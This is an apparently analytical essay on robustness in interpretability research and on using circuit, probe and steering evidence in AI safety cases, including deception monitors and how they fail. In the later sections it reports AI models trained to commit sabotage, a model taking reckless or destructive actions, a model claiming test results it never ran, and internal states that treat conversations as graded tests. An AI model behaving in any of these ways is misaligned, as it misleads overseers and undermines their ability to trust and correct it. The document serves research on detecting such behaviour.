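The population biologist Richard Levins proposed robustness analysis in 1966 as a way to learn from models known to be false. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Schupbach 2018, *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*). A model of predators and prey, for example, has to simplify, so its results might come from the simplifications instead of the biology. Levins therefore advised trying several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently, and trusting what they all imply.

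Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence unless the models are independent or we know that one of them is true. If one of three models is true and all three imply a result, the result must be true. But if all three could be false, they may agree only because of a shared assumption, and Levins's models share one by design. Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that such results have some confirmation even without direct empirical evidence. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen thinks that any empirical confirmation is indirect and doesn't ensure that the result is highly probable.

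*Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) reprints the 1981 essay in which William Wimsatt extended Levins's idea from models to instruments, experiments and the senses. We trust that a table is real partly because its edges are in the same place when we look and when we touch. Wimsatt's procedure is to collect several independent ways of detecting something, find what stays the same across them, work out when it does, and explain any failures. If each of n methods is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are wrong is pⁿ, which is 0.008 for three methods with p = 0.2. Wimsatt also warns of "illusory robustness", which occurs when we wrongly assume the methods are independent.

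Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, cautions that an argument for one kind of robustness may not support another. Interpretability methods intervene on a real network or record from it, so they are more like measurements than like Levins's models, and Orzack and Sober's objection applies less strongly to them. Agreement between methods also differs from invariance, because it makes a claim more secure without extending the range of conditions where the claim is known to hold. If three methods agree that a head matters on base IOI prompts, we can be surer of that claim, but we have learned nothing about DoubleIO prompts.

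### How much a second method adds

Wimsatt's pⁿ is not the probability that the finding is false, because that probability also depends on how plausible the finding was beforehand. Suppose 200 of a network's 1,000 heads contribute to some behaviour, so each head has a prior probability of 0.2 of contributing. A method detects 80% of the heads that contribute and wrongly reports 20% of those that don't. It therefore reports 160 heads correctly and 160 wrongly, so each reported head has a 0.5 probability of contributing.

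If a second method has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, it confirms 128 of the 160 correct heads and 32 of the 160 wrong ones, so a head on both lists has a probability of 128/160, or 0.8, of being correct. If it makes exactly the same errors, it returns the same 320 heads and the probability stays at 0.5. The middle row of the table is for a second method that reuses the first method's results for a random half of the heads and tests the rest independently.

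| Second method | Probability if both methods report the head | Probability if only the first does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Copies half of the verdicts | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Copies all of the verdicts | 0.5 | Never happens |

If the second method copies half of its results from the first, the gain from agreement falls by two thirds. Disagreement is still just as informative, because the methods can disagree only about heads that the second one tested independently. Two methods with a lot in common are therefore more useful for exposing mistakes than for confirming findings.

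### Diversity as ruling out rivals

Schupbach argues that we should ask whether each new method rules out an explanation that the earlier ones left open, rather than whether the methods are independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that the unusual shape of that plant's pollen caused the motion, but other pollens moved in the same way. He then suspected a vital force, but powdered minerals moved too. Physicists later explained the motion by the movement of the liquid's molecules. Brown's experiments were good evidence because each eliminated a remaining explanation, even though they were far from independent. They shared most of their set-up, and seeing motion in one pollen makes it more likely that we will see it in another.

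On this account, a new method adds evidence if we would expect it to give the same result as earlier methods under the favoured hypothesis, but a different result under some surviving rival. Eliminating the rival supports the favoured hypothesis more if the rival was plausible and fitted the earlier evidence well. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account has limits when the methods are models, but it suits experiments on a network.

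In the 1,000-head example, a near copy of the first method can raise the probability that a reported head is correct as much as an independent method does. Suppose that flawed corrupted prompts caused 120 of the first method's 160 wrong reports, and that the second method differs only in using better prompts. If the new prompts cause no errors of their own, the second method reports the same 160 correct heads and only 40 of the wrong ones. The probability that a head on both lists is correct is then 160/200, or 0.8 again. A researcher choosing a second method should therefore first consider what else could have produced the first result.

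| Rival explanation of a head's high score | Change that would test it |
|---|---|
| The gradient misjudges the effect of patching | Patch the head |
| The corrupted prompts alter the grammar as well as the name | Corrupt the prompts in another way |
| The head follows word order, which matches the answer in these prompts | Use prompts with the names in both orders |
| The head lowers the wrong name instead of raising the right one | Measure each name's logit separately |
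| The head survived because of one pruning threshold | Repeat with different thresholds |
| Any network of this design would give the same result | Use networks with random weights |

### Where interpretability tools share errors

EAP-IG estimates the effects of patching, so when the two agree, the estimate was accurate. Their agreement doesn't show that the corrupted prompts or the metric were suitable, because both methods normally use the same prompts and metric.

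A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as which name is the indirect object, from a network's activations. It needs no corrupted prompts or output metric, so it avoids some of patching's errors. But researchers may use the same prompts for both methods. If the indirect object always comes first in those prompts, a probe for the indirect object may instead detect the first name, and patching may pick out heads that copy the first name. Both methods would then support the same wrong conclusion, that the network tracks the indirect object.

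Sparse autoencoders change the units of analysis from neurons to features. On Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of autoencoder features were about as task-specific as neuron circuits, with roughly a tenth as many units (226 on average instead of 2,242). The specificity is therefore not peculiar to neurons, but it could still come from a fault in the prompts, the corruptions, the metric or EAP-IG, because both analyses used the same ones. The autoencoders also introduced error, leaving between 6% and 53% of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer.

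### Two attribution methods on the same tasks

Li and Subramani ran a second attribution method, relevance patching (RelP), on all six of their tasks. Both RelP and EAP-IG multiply the difference between a component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts by a gradient. EAP-IG averages gradients along the path between the two prompts, while RelP computes a single gradient at the corrupted prompt, using modified rules that treat attention patterns and normalization factors as constants.

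Both methods therefore miss any component that does exactly the same thing on both prompts. The difference is zero, so both scores are zero, however much the network needs that component. The methods also used the same prompts, corruptions and metric (the log probability of the correct answer), which should have made agreement easy.

Even so, the two methods mostly disagreed. The rank correlation between their scores for attention heads and MLP blocks averaged 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. By comparison, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

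Wimsatt's essay discusses a test from psychology, proposed by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959, which requires that different ways of measuring one trait agree and that measurements of different traits not agree merely because they share a method. EAP-IG's circuits fail this test, since the method used to find a circuit predicts its contents better than the task does. One reason is that EAP-IG selects so many MLP blocks whatever the task. RelP's circuits for different tasks overlapped much less, sharing 11–31% of their combined components, depending on the model and the size of the circuit.

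The ablation results help interpret the disagreement. In the table, "extra damage" is how much more of its original accuracy the model lost when Li and Subramani zeroed the circuit than when they zeroed a matched random set.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Extra damage, EAP-IG circuits | 56% | 49% |
| Extra damage, RelP circuits | 11% | 50% |

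For heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG found components that mattered much more to the models' performance than those the other method found, although many of them are needed for every task. For neurons, the two methods chose mostly different sets, yet ablating either set did about equal damage. Perhaps each method found part of a larger group of important neurons. Ablating the neurons unique to each set, separately and then together, would help settle this.

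The methods agreed much more closely on general properties of circuits. On Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between them was 0.92 for how often components recur across examples and 0.87 for the specificity gap. The conclusion that neuron circuits are more specific than circuits of heads and MLP blocks therefore holds when the attribution method changes, but the list of components in "the addition circuit" depends on the method.

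### Random networks and known circuits

The error rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in the worked example were invented. Researchers can estimate a method's real rates by running it on networks where they already know the answer.

The simplest case is a network that has no mechanism to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many spots. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results in which attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

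The remedy it proposes is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomized copies of the network. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual 5% threshold. If 3 out of 100 copies match the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model, using 100 randomized copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is present in the individual words and survives random layers. We can therefore credit training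 only with the trained network's advantage over the random ones.

How the researcher randomizes the network determines what the comparison can show. To test probes that predict a place's location from its name, the paper randomized the transformer blocks of Pythia-160M but kept its trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random blocks, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better. The trained blocks therefore add some information about location, but most of what the probes recover is already in the embeddings.

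Beating a random network is a weak test, as acknowledged in the paper. A circuit can pass it and still be the wrong circuit. To estimate how often a method finds the right components, researchers need networks whose mechanisms are known. InterpBench provides small transformers trained to implement chosen circuits. MIB, a benchmark from which Li and Subramani took several of their datasets, compares methods on common tasks. But in an ordinary language model the correct circuit is unknown, so a benchmark can mainly score how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

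Researchers can also use known circuits to measure whether two methods' errors are independent, instead of assuming it. In the 1,000-head example, each method wrongly reports 160 heads. If the errors are independent, about 32 of these heads should appear on both lists. If 150 do, agreement between the methods is very weak evidence that a head was reported correctly. This measurement is better than a guess, but it may not carry over to a large language model, whose circuits could be messier than those of a small network trained for the purpose.

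### Consensus from one set of scores

In Parekh's CIRCUS method, agreement between pruning settings is useful but not independent. The method keeps a core of edges that survive every setting, and classes the rest as contingent (kept by at least half the settings) or noise (kept by fewer than half).

If each setting is stricter than the last, the edges common to all of them are just those kept by the strictest one, so the consensus adds no information. With three settings of this kind, the consensus matched a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B. Parekh therefore crossed the thresholds, so that some settings kept few nodes but many edges and others kept many nodes but few edges. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single setting's circuit on only 8 of the 50 prompts.

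Parekh also patched the core's nodes from one prompt into another on 20 prompts. This moved the output 57% as far towards the first prompt's answer as patching every node that any setting had kept. Patching as many random nodes as there are in the core moved it only 20% as far. This result is better evidence for the core than its stability is, because patching doesn't rely on the attribution scores being accurate.

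In Schupbach's terms, CIRCUS eliminates the rival explanation that an edge is in the circuit only because of the chosen threshold, but it can't rule out the possibility that the shared scores are wrong. In one analysis, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and its estimated ablation effect was only 0.29. "Noise" is also too strong a label for edges that don't recur, because some of them may be interchangeable with other edges.

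The certified circuits of Anani and colleagues address a different rival explanation, that a component's place in the circuit depends on a few particular examples. With the same 1,000 subsamples, their stricter voting rule gave smaller and more accurate circuits than a simple majority vote. But all the votes come from one discovery method, as in any scheme that only resamples the data, so their agreement is not an independent check on that method.

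### When methods disagree

When methods disagree, one of them may be wrong. They may also have estimated different quantities or found different parts of the same mechanism. A small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how the last two can happen. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1.

Suppose the output is 1 if either A or B is 1, and that both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If we patch the corrupted value of A into the clean run, the output stays at 1 because B is still 1, so A looks irrelevant. If we patch the clean value of A into the corrupted run, the output changes to 1, so A looks decisive. Both results are correct, since A is sufficient for the output but not necessary. This may explain some of the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP, because RelP's gradient corresponds to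 patching clean values into the corrupted run, whereas EAP-IG averages over most of the path between the two prompts.

Suppose that one search returns only A and another returns only B. The two circuits don't overlap, yet each reproduces the output perfectly when the other component is set to zero. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't resolve the disagreement, since they are the same size, but an intervention can. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The circuit containing only A fails in the same way when we set B to 1 instead. Only the circuit with both components predicts the output correctly in every case.

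Williams and colleagues give another reason not to assume that a disagreement between methods means one is wrong. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and suggest judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. That is a reasonable defence when one method describes a network in terms of heads and another in terms of autoencoder features. It doesn't apply to EAP-IG and RelP, which rank the same set of heads and MLP blocks, because whether ablating a given head lowers accuracy on a given set of prompts doesn't depend on which decomposition we prefer.

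It makes sense to investigate a disagreement in this order:

1. Compare the prompts, corruptions, metrics, units and direction of patching. Rerun the methods with as many of these matched as possible.
2. Run both methods on random networks and on networks with known circuits. A method that performs badly there deserves less weight.
3. Take the components that only one method found and patch them in both directions, using new prompts.
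4. Ablate the components unique to each list, first separately and then together.

If the disagreement disappears at the first step, the methods were probably measuring different things. If joint ablation does much more damage than the separate ablations combined, the two lists probably contain components that substitute for each other, and the circuit should include both. If patching a component in either direction has no effect, and neither does ablating it along with the others, it is probably a false finding. If these tests don't resolve the disagreement, the researcher should report both circuits as candidates.

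## Using circuit evidence for safety claims about untested inputs

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Nobody can test a language model on every input it will receive, so a safety case has to extrapolate. Knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour might help, because it gives a reason to expect the same behaviour on inputs that differ in kind from the tested ones.

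Suppose researchers find an internal signal that separates a model's lies from its honest answers. They try it on 300 lies told in reply to short English questions, and it flags all of them. The model's developer wants to argue that the signal would also reveal deception in a day-long coding session.

### What 300 successes establish

If the signal misses a fraction p of lies, the chance that it misses none of 300 independently sampled ones is

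(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 0.01 this is 0.049. A miss rate above about 1% would therefore have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time, so the researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, n samples with no misses give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, so bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million samples.

The bound applies only to the distribution the researchers sampled. Suppose 5% of the lies the model tells in use are of a kind missing from the sample. The signal might miss all of those, so the bound on the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or about 6%. If the model will be used only for long coding sessions, and the sample contains only short questions, all its lies in use are of the missing kind and the bound is 100%, even if the researchers test three million more short questions.

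Sampling bounds the miss rate on a new distribution if no input is much more common there than in the test. If every input is at most five times as likely in use as in the test, a 1% miss rate in the test can rise to at most 5% in use. The bound doesn't apply to kinds of input that had no chance of being sampled.

### Four premises

The developer needs four premises to extend the result to coding sessions. For each premise, the table gives an example of how it could fail and a relevant test.

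| Premise | How it could fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The same mechanism operates on the new inputs | When Yao and colleagues added an adverb, the sufficiency of their agreement circuit fell to 42% | Repeat the activation swaps on the new kind of input, with predictions recorded beforehand |
| No other route produces the behaviour | Backup heads supply much of the IOI answer once the name movers are gone | Ablate the mechanism on the new inputs and check whether the behaviour disappears |
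| The signal keeps its meaning | A probe trained on prompts where the lies are longer than the honest answers may detect length | Vary length and other suspects while holding honesty fixed, then do the reverse |
| Later training has not changed the mechanism | In one Pythia-410M network, none of the 12 neurons needed for agreement at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end | Repeat the tests on the exact checkpoint that people will use |

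The premise about other routes matters most for claims that deception is absent. Safety cases usually need to show that a low signal means no deception, which is false if the model can deceive by even one route that doesn't raise the signal. The premise doesn't matter if the developer claims only that a high signal means deception.

Doubts about the premises also add up. If we are 90% confident in each of the four premises and they are independent, we should be only 66% (0.9⁴) confident that all of them hold. If they are not independent, the figure could be as low as 60%. The conclusion might still be true if a premise fails, but the argument would no longer support it.

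### Causal features on shifted inputs

The best evidence that mechanisms help with extrapolation comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, each with two shifts in the input. In IOI, one shift put the names in another language. In PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price falls between two amounts, one shift changed the currency format, for example by using a lira sign instead of a dollar sign.

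Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the variables that the known algorithm requires. For IOI the variable is the position of the repeated name. The method has four steps:

1. Use distributed alignment search to find the part of the residual stream that carries the variable, on ordinary prompts.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and store that part of its activations.
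3. Insert it into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Score the new prompt by how often the outputs change as the algorithm implies.

This is an interchange intervention with the new prompt as the source. If the answers don't change as they should, the model probably didn't compute the variable properly on the new prompt, and its answer there is suspect.

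Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | PriceTag, usual | PriceTag, new currency | IOI, usual | IOI, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
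| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe on the causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

On the usual PriceTag prompts, the two probes looked equally good and both beat counterfactual simulation. When the currency changed, counterfactual simulation beat both probes. Nobody could have told from the usual prompts alone which method would still work after the change. Across all the tasks, counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and improved average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

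These results support the idea that features with a causal role are safer to rely on than features that merely correlate with the outcome, but they are limited as evidence for a safety case. Every shift kept the task the same and changed only details that shouldn't affect the answer, whereas moving from a short question to a coding session changes what the model has to do. The method also needs a known mechanism. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the researchers could use little more than the shared question format, and on the usual prompts the model's confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

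The result also depended on the scoring method. The 0.856 for the new currency comes from a version that extracts the final answer from the model's text. A version that used the probabilities of the first few tokens scored 0.624, no better than the last-token probe.

High interchange accuracy was not enough to predict correctness either. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is correct. A feature can therefore pass every interchange test and still not predict errors that arise later in the network.

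Counterfactual simulation checks whether the mechanism is operating on each new input, so it tests the first premise instead of assuming it. Because it examines every input, it also doesn't provide the extrapolation the developer wants, and it is more useful as a monitor than as a reason to expect good behaviour in advance.

A monitor's AUC is a poor guide to what share of its alarms are real, because that share also depends on how rare harmful outputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 leads to a harmful output, and a monitor flags 90% of those inputs and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

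### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested them on 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The models are now old, but the study's design is still good.

Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the trait. Tan and colleagues calculated the vector v by subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other and averaging over the dataset. They added λv to the activations for seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these differences against λ. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended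 effect.

Steering was unreliable even on inputs from the same distribution. On several datasets, almost half of the individual questions had a negative slope. The average slope can still be positive in such cases. For example, if half the questions have a slope of 2 and half have a slope of −1, the average is 0.5. Part of the variation came from whether the desired answer was labeled "A" or "B", even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they calculated the vector. The vector's effect therefore depended partly on the format of the question as well as on the trait.

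Tan and colleagues shifted the inputs by adding instructions, in the system or user message, to show more or less of the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly worked on these too. The rank correlation between steerability on the original and shifted prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, although average steerability was lower after the shift. Vectors also transferred better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly, though this correlation was weak. This is a concern for safety because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

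*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two warning signs in the activations used to compute a steering vector. The first is low directional agreement, where agreement is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences it averages. If the difference is (1, 0) for one question and (−0.8, 0) for another, the vector is (0.1, 0). It points the same way as the first difference and the opposite way to the second, so the agreement is zero. The second sign is poor separation between the activations for the two kinds of answer. Both are easy to check on the prompts researchers already have, but they would have to collect activations on a new kind of input to find out whether agreement is also high there.

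### Probes for deception and harmful requests

Evidence on whether deception probes transfer is mixed. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on Qwen models also detects deception in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Activations in different models have different dimensions, so the method represents each activation by its cosine similarity to the same model's activations for 48 shared reference inputs. Each activation becomes 48 numbers, whichever model it comes from, so the same probe can be applied to every model. The probe also transferred between languages and between different ways of eliciting a lie, such as role play.

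*Rift* checked whether its probe was just detecting prompt length. The cross-language result held up under this check, but the transfer between model families was more fragile. In every condition, a prompt template elicited the lie. Deception that nobody asked for is a different kind of case, and the developer in the example needs the signal to still indicate deception there.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes on Google's Gemini models perform worse on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. It describes this as unsurprising, because language models themselves do worse in those settings and a probe only reads their activations. A day-long coding session has both a long context and many turns.

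Probes for harmful requests have had similar problems. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *False Sense of Security*, which, according to its subtitle, explains why such probes fail to generalize. Joshi and colleagues cite other 2025 work in which probes on sparse autoencoder features failed under distribution shift.

These failures show that high accuracy on the training distribution is poor evidence of accuracy on any other, as do the probe results in Huang and colleagues' PriceTag experiment. An internal signal may still work on new inputs, and a study that tests a probe on long conversations can support a claim about long conversations.

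### Interpretability evidence in Anthropic's risk documents

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes several person-weeks of interpretability work on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The company thinks this work would probably have caught coherent misaligned goals that are active in a wide range of contexts. It does not think the same of misalignment that appears only in particular contexts and was inactive in the ones studied.

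This is close to a scoped claim, since it gives a domain and an expected failure, but it lacks a measured detection rate. The same report describes an exercise in which a person and an automated agent examined five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to commit sabotage but not to conceal it. They identified all three and wrongly flagged neither of the others. Three successes out of three is encouraging, but it shows with 95% confidence only that such an audit finds at least 37% of models like these. Anthropic adds that it has not fully repeated such exercises with its newest tools or on its most capable models.

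Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes the white-box work on recent models (work that looks at their internals) as "limited" and as a further reassurance alongside behavioural tests, training data reviews and monitoring. In earlier experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, small changes to the training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, but Anthropic has significantly less confidence that this finding applies to Mythos Preview because it is much more capable.

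In later documents, Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to understand behaviour already observed. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic analysed the model's internals and concludes that the model represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. This is useful evidence about the observed cases, but not about how often the model takes such actions elsewhere.

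Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the method in more detail. A natural language autoencoder turns the activation at one token into a written description. A Claude-based investigator used these descriptions to look for cases where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In one coding session, the model reported that its second strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, but the descriptions at those tokens indicated that it had never run the tests. Readers can confirm the description in this case because the session had no tools for running code.

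Two of the premises are weak here. All the activations analysed came from an early snapshot of the model, whereas most of the card's other evaluations used the final one, so the results can't show whether later training changed these internal states. Behavioural monitoring had also already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so they are a poor sample of ordinary use.

The descriptions also raise a problem for the behavioural tests. In a long simulated conversation about emotional support, they described the exchange as a graded exercise, although the text did not mention grading. If a model's internal state distinguishes tests from real use, real use may differ in kind from the tests even when the wording is the same.

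Anthropic did not treat any of these findings as a sign of significant misalignment, but it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The interpretability evidence covered little of the model's use, so it seems right that it did not outweigh the new evidence about behaviour.

### Whether extrapolation needs a mechanism

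One view is that only knowledge of a mechanism can justify claims about inputs that differ in kind from those tested. A failure rate measured on one distribution implies nothing about another without some link between them, and the obvious link is that the same process produces the behaviour in both. Joshi and colleagues come close to this view, arguing that before using a method where safety depends on it, we have to ask why it works and when it will stop working.

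We can sometimes predict how a model will behave on untested inputs without knowing the mechanism. Tan and colleagues' correlation of 0.891 lets us predict fairly well which of their steering vectors will still work when the instructions change, but it doesn't explain why. A known mechanism can also mislead us about new inputs, as Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit does on TripleIO prompts, so researchers have to test a mechanism on varied inputs before they can rely on it for new ones.

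Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability is one imperfect layer of evidence among several. On this view, an unreliable method can still be worth using. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an interpretability audit catches half of those, 10% get past both.

An audit of a model's internals, used as a second layer of safety checks, has to catch problems that behavioural tests miss. If researchers examine the internals only on the prompts from those tests, both layers depend on the same choice of prompts and can miss the same problem. An audit that also covers a random sample of ordinary transcripts would add more than one limited to the test prompts.

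Nanda and colleagues also argued in 2025 for "pragmatic interpretability". As Joshi and colleagues summarize it, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. To catch deception by coding agents, for example, they might test whether a method catches deceptions that researchers have planted in coding sessions. This test doesn't require a full account of the mechanism. The approach also guards against relying on internal metrics, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, which can look good without showing that researchers have learned anything about the model.

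Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no amount of that data can show which one a feature tracks. Similarly, if every planted deception involves role play, a monitor that detects role play will get a perfect score.

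The reply is right, but a pragmatist can accept it and add test cases with planted deception but no role play, and others with role play but no deception. The two sides then disagree mainly about alternatives nobody has thought of. Causal theory is more promising here, because researchers can use it to prove that a method recovers the right variables under stated assumptions. However, those assumptions must also hold on the new inputs, and researchers can't check them on inputs they don't have.

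How much a proxy can establish also depends on what people will do with the result. Joshi and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary separates the two classes. Steering requires identifying the right group of dimensions, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual dimensions. A proxy test might therefore be good enough for a deception monitor but give little support for an edit meant to remove deception.

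### Matching the tests to the claim

For claims about new kinds of input, the number of kinds tested matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose researchers test a monitor on n kinds of input that they left out of its training, and it passes on all of them. If they chose the kinds at random, the calculation is the same as for a circuit found in all n networks examined, and it takes 59 kinds to be 95% confident that the monitor would pass on at least 95% of all kinds. But nobody has a list of all kinds to choose from, and researchers tend to pick the ones that are easy to write, so even 59 may be too few.

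The table sets out what each claim requires, from the weakest to the strongest. Each row assumes the tests in the rows above it.

| Claim | What researchers must have tested |
|---|---|
| The signal tracks the behaviour on inputs like those sampled | A random held-out sample from a stated distribution, on the checkpoint in use |
| The mechanism produces the behaviour on those inputs | Swaps and ablations with the rest of the model running, including joint ablation with possible backups |
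| The signal works on a named new kind of input | A sample of that kind, with the error reported separately, and controls for length, format and language |
| The signal works on kinds of input that nobody has sampled | Many held-out kinds that differ in several ways at once, successful predictions of where it fails, and a check on each new input that the mechanism is operating |
| The model never shows the behaviour within a defined set of inputs | Every input in the set, or a proof that covers them all |
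| The model never shows the behaviour on any input | No sample is enough, and existing proof methods cover only small regions of input for small networks |

The developer with 300 short questions has support for only the first claim, and only if the sample was random and came from the checkpoint in use. If the developer also did the interventions in the second row and planted deceptions in a few hundred long coding sessions, the results could support the third claim, at least for the kind of deception planted. If the safety case depends on the fourth claim and the developer has tried only two or three kinds of input, it would be better to restrict the model to those kinds or to base the argument on safeguards that don't depend on the signal.
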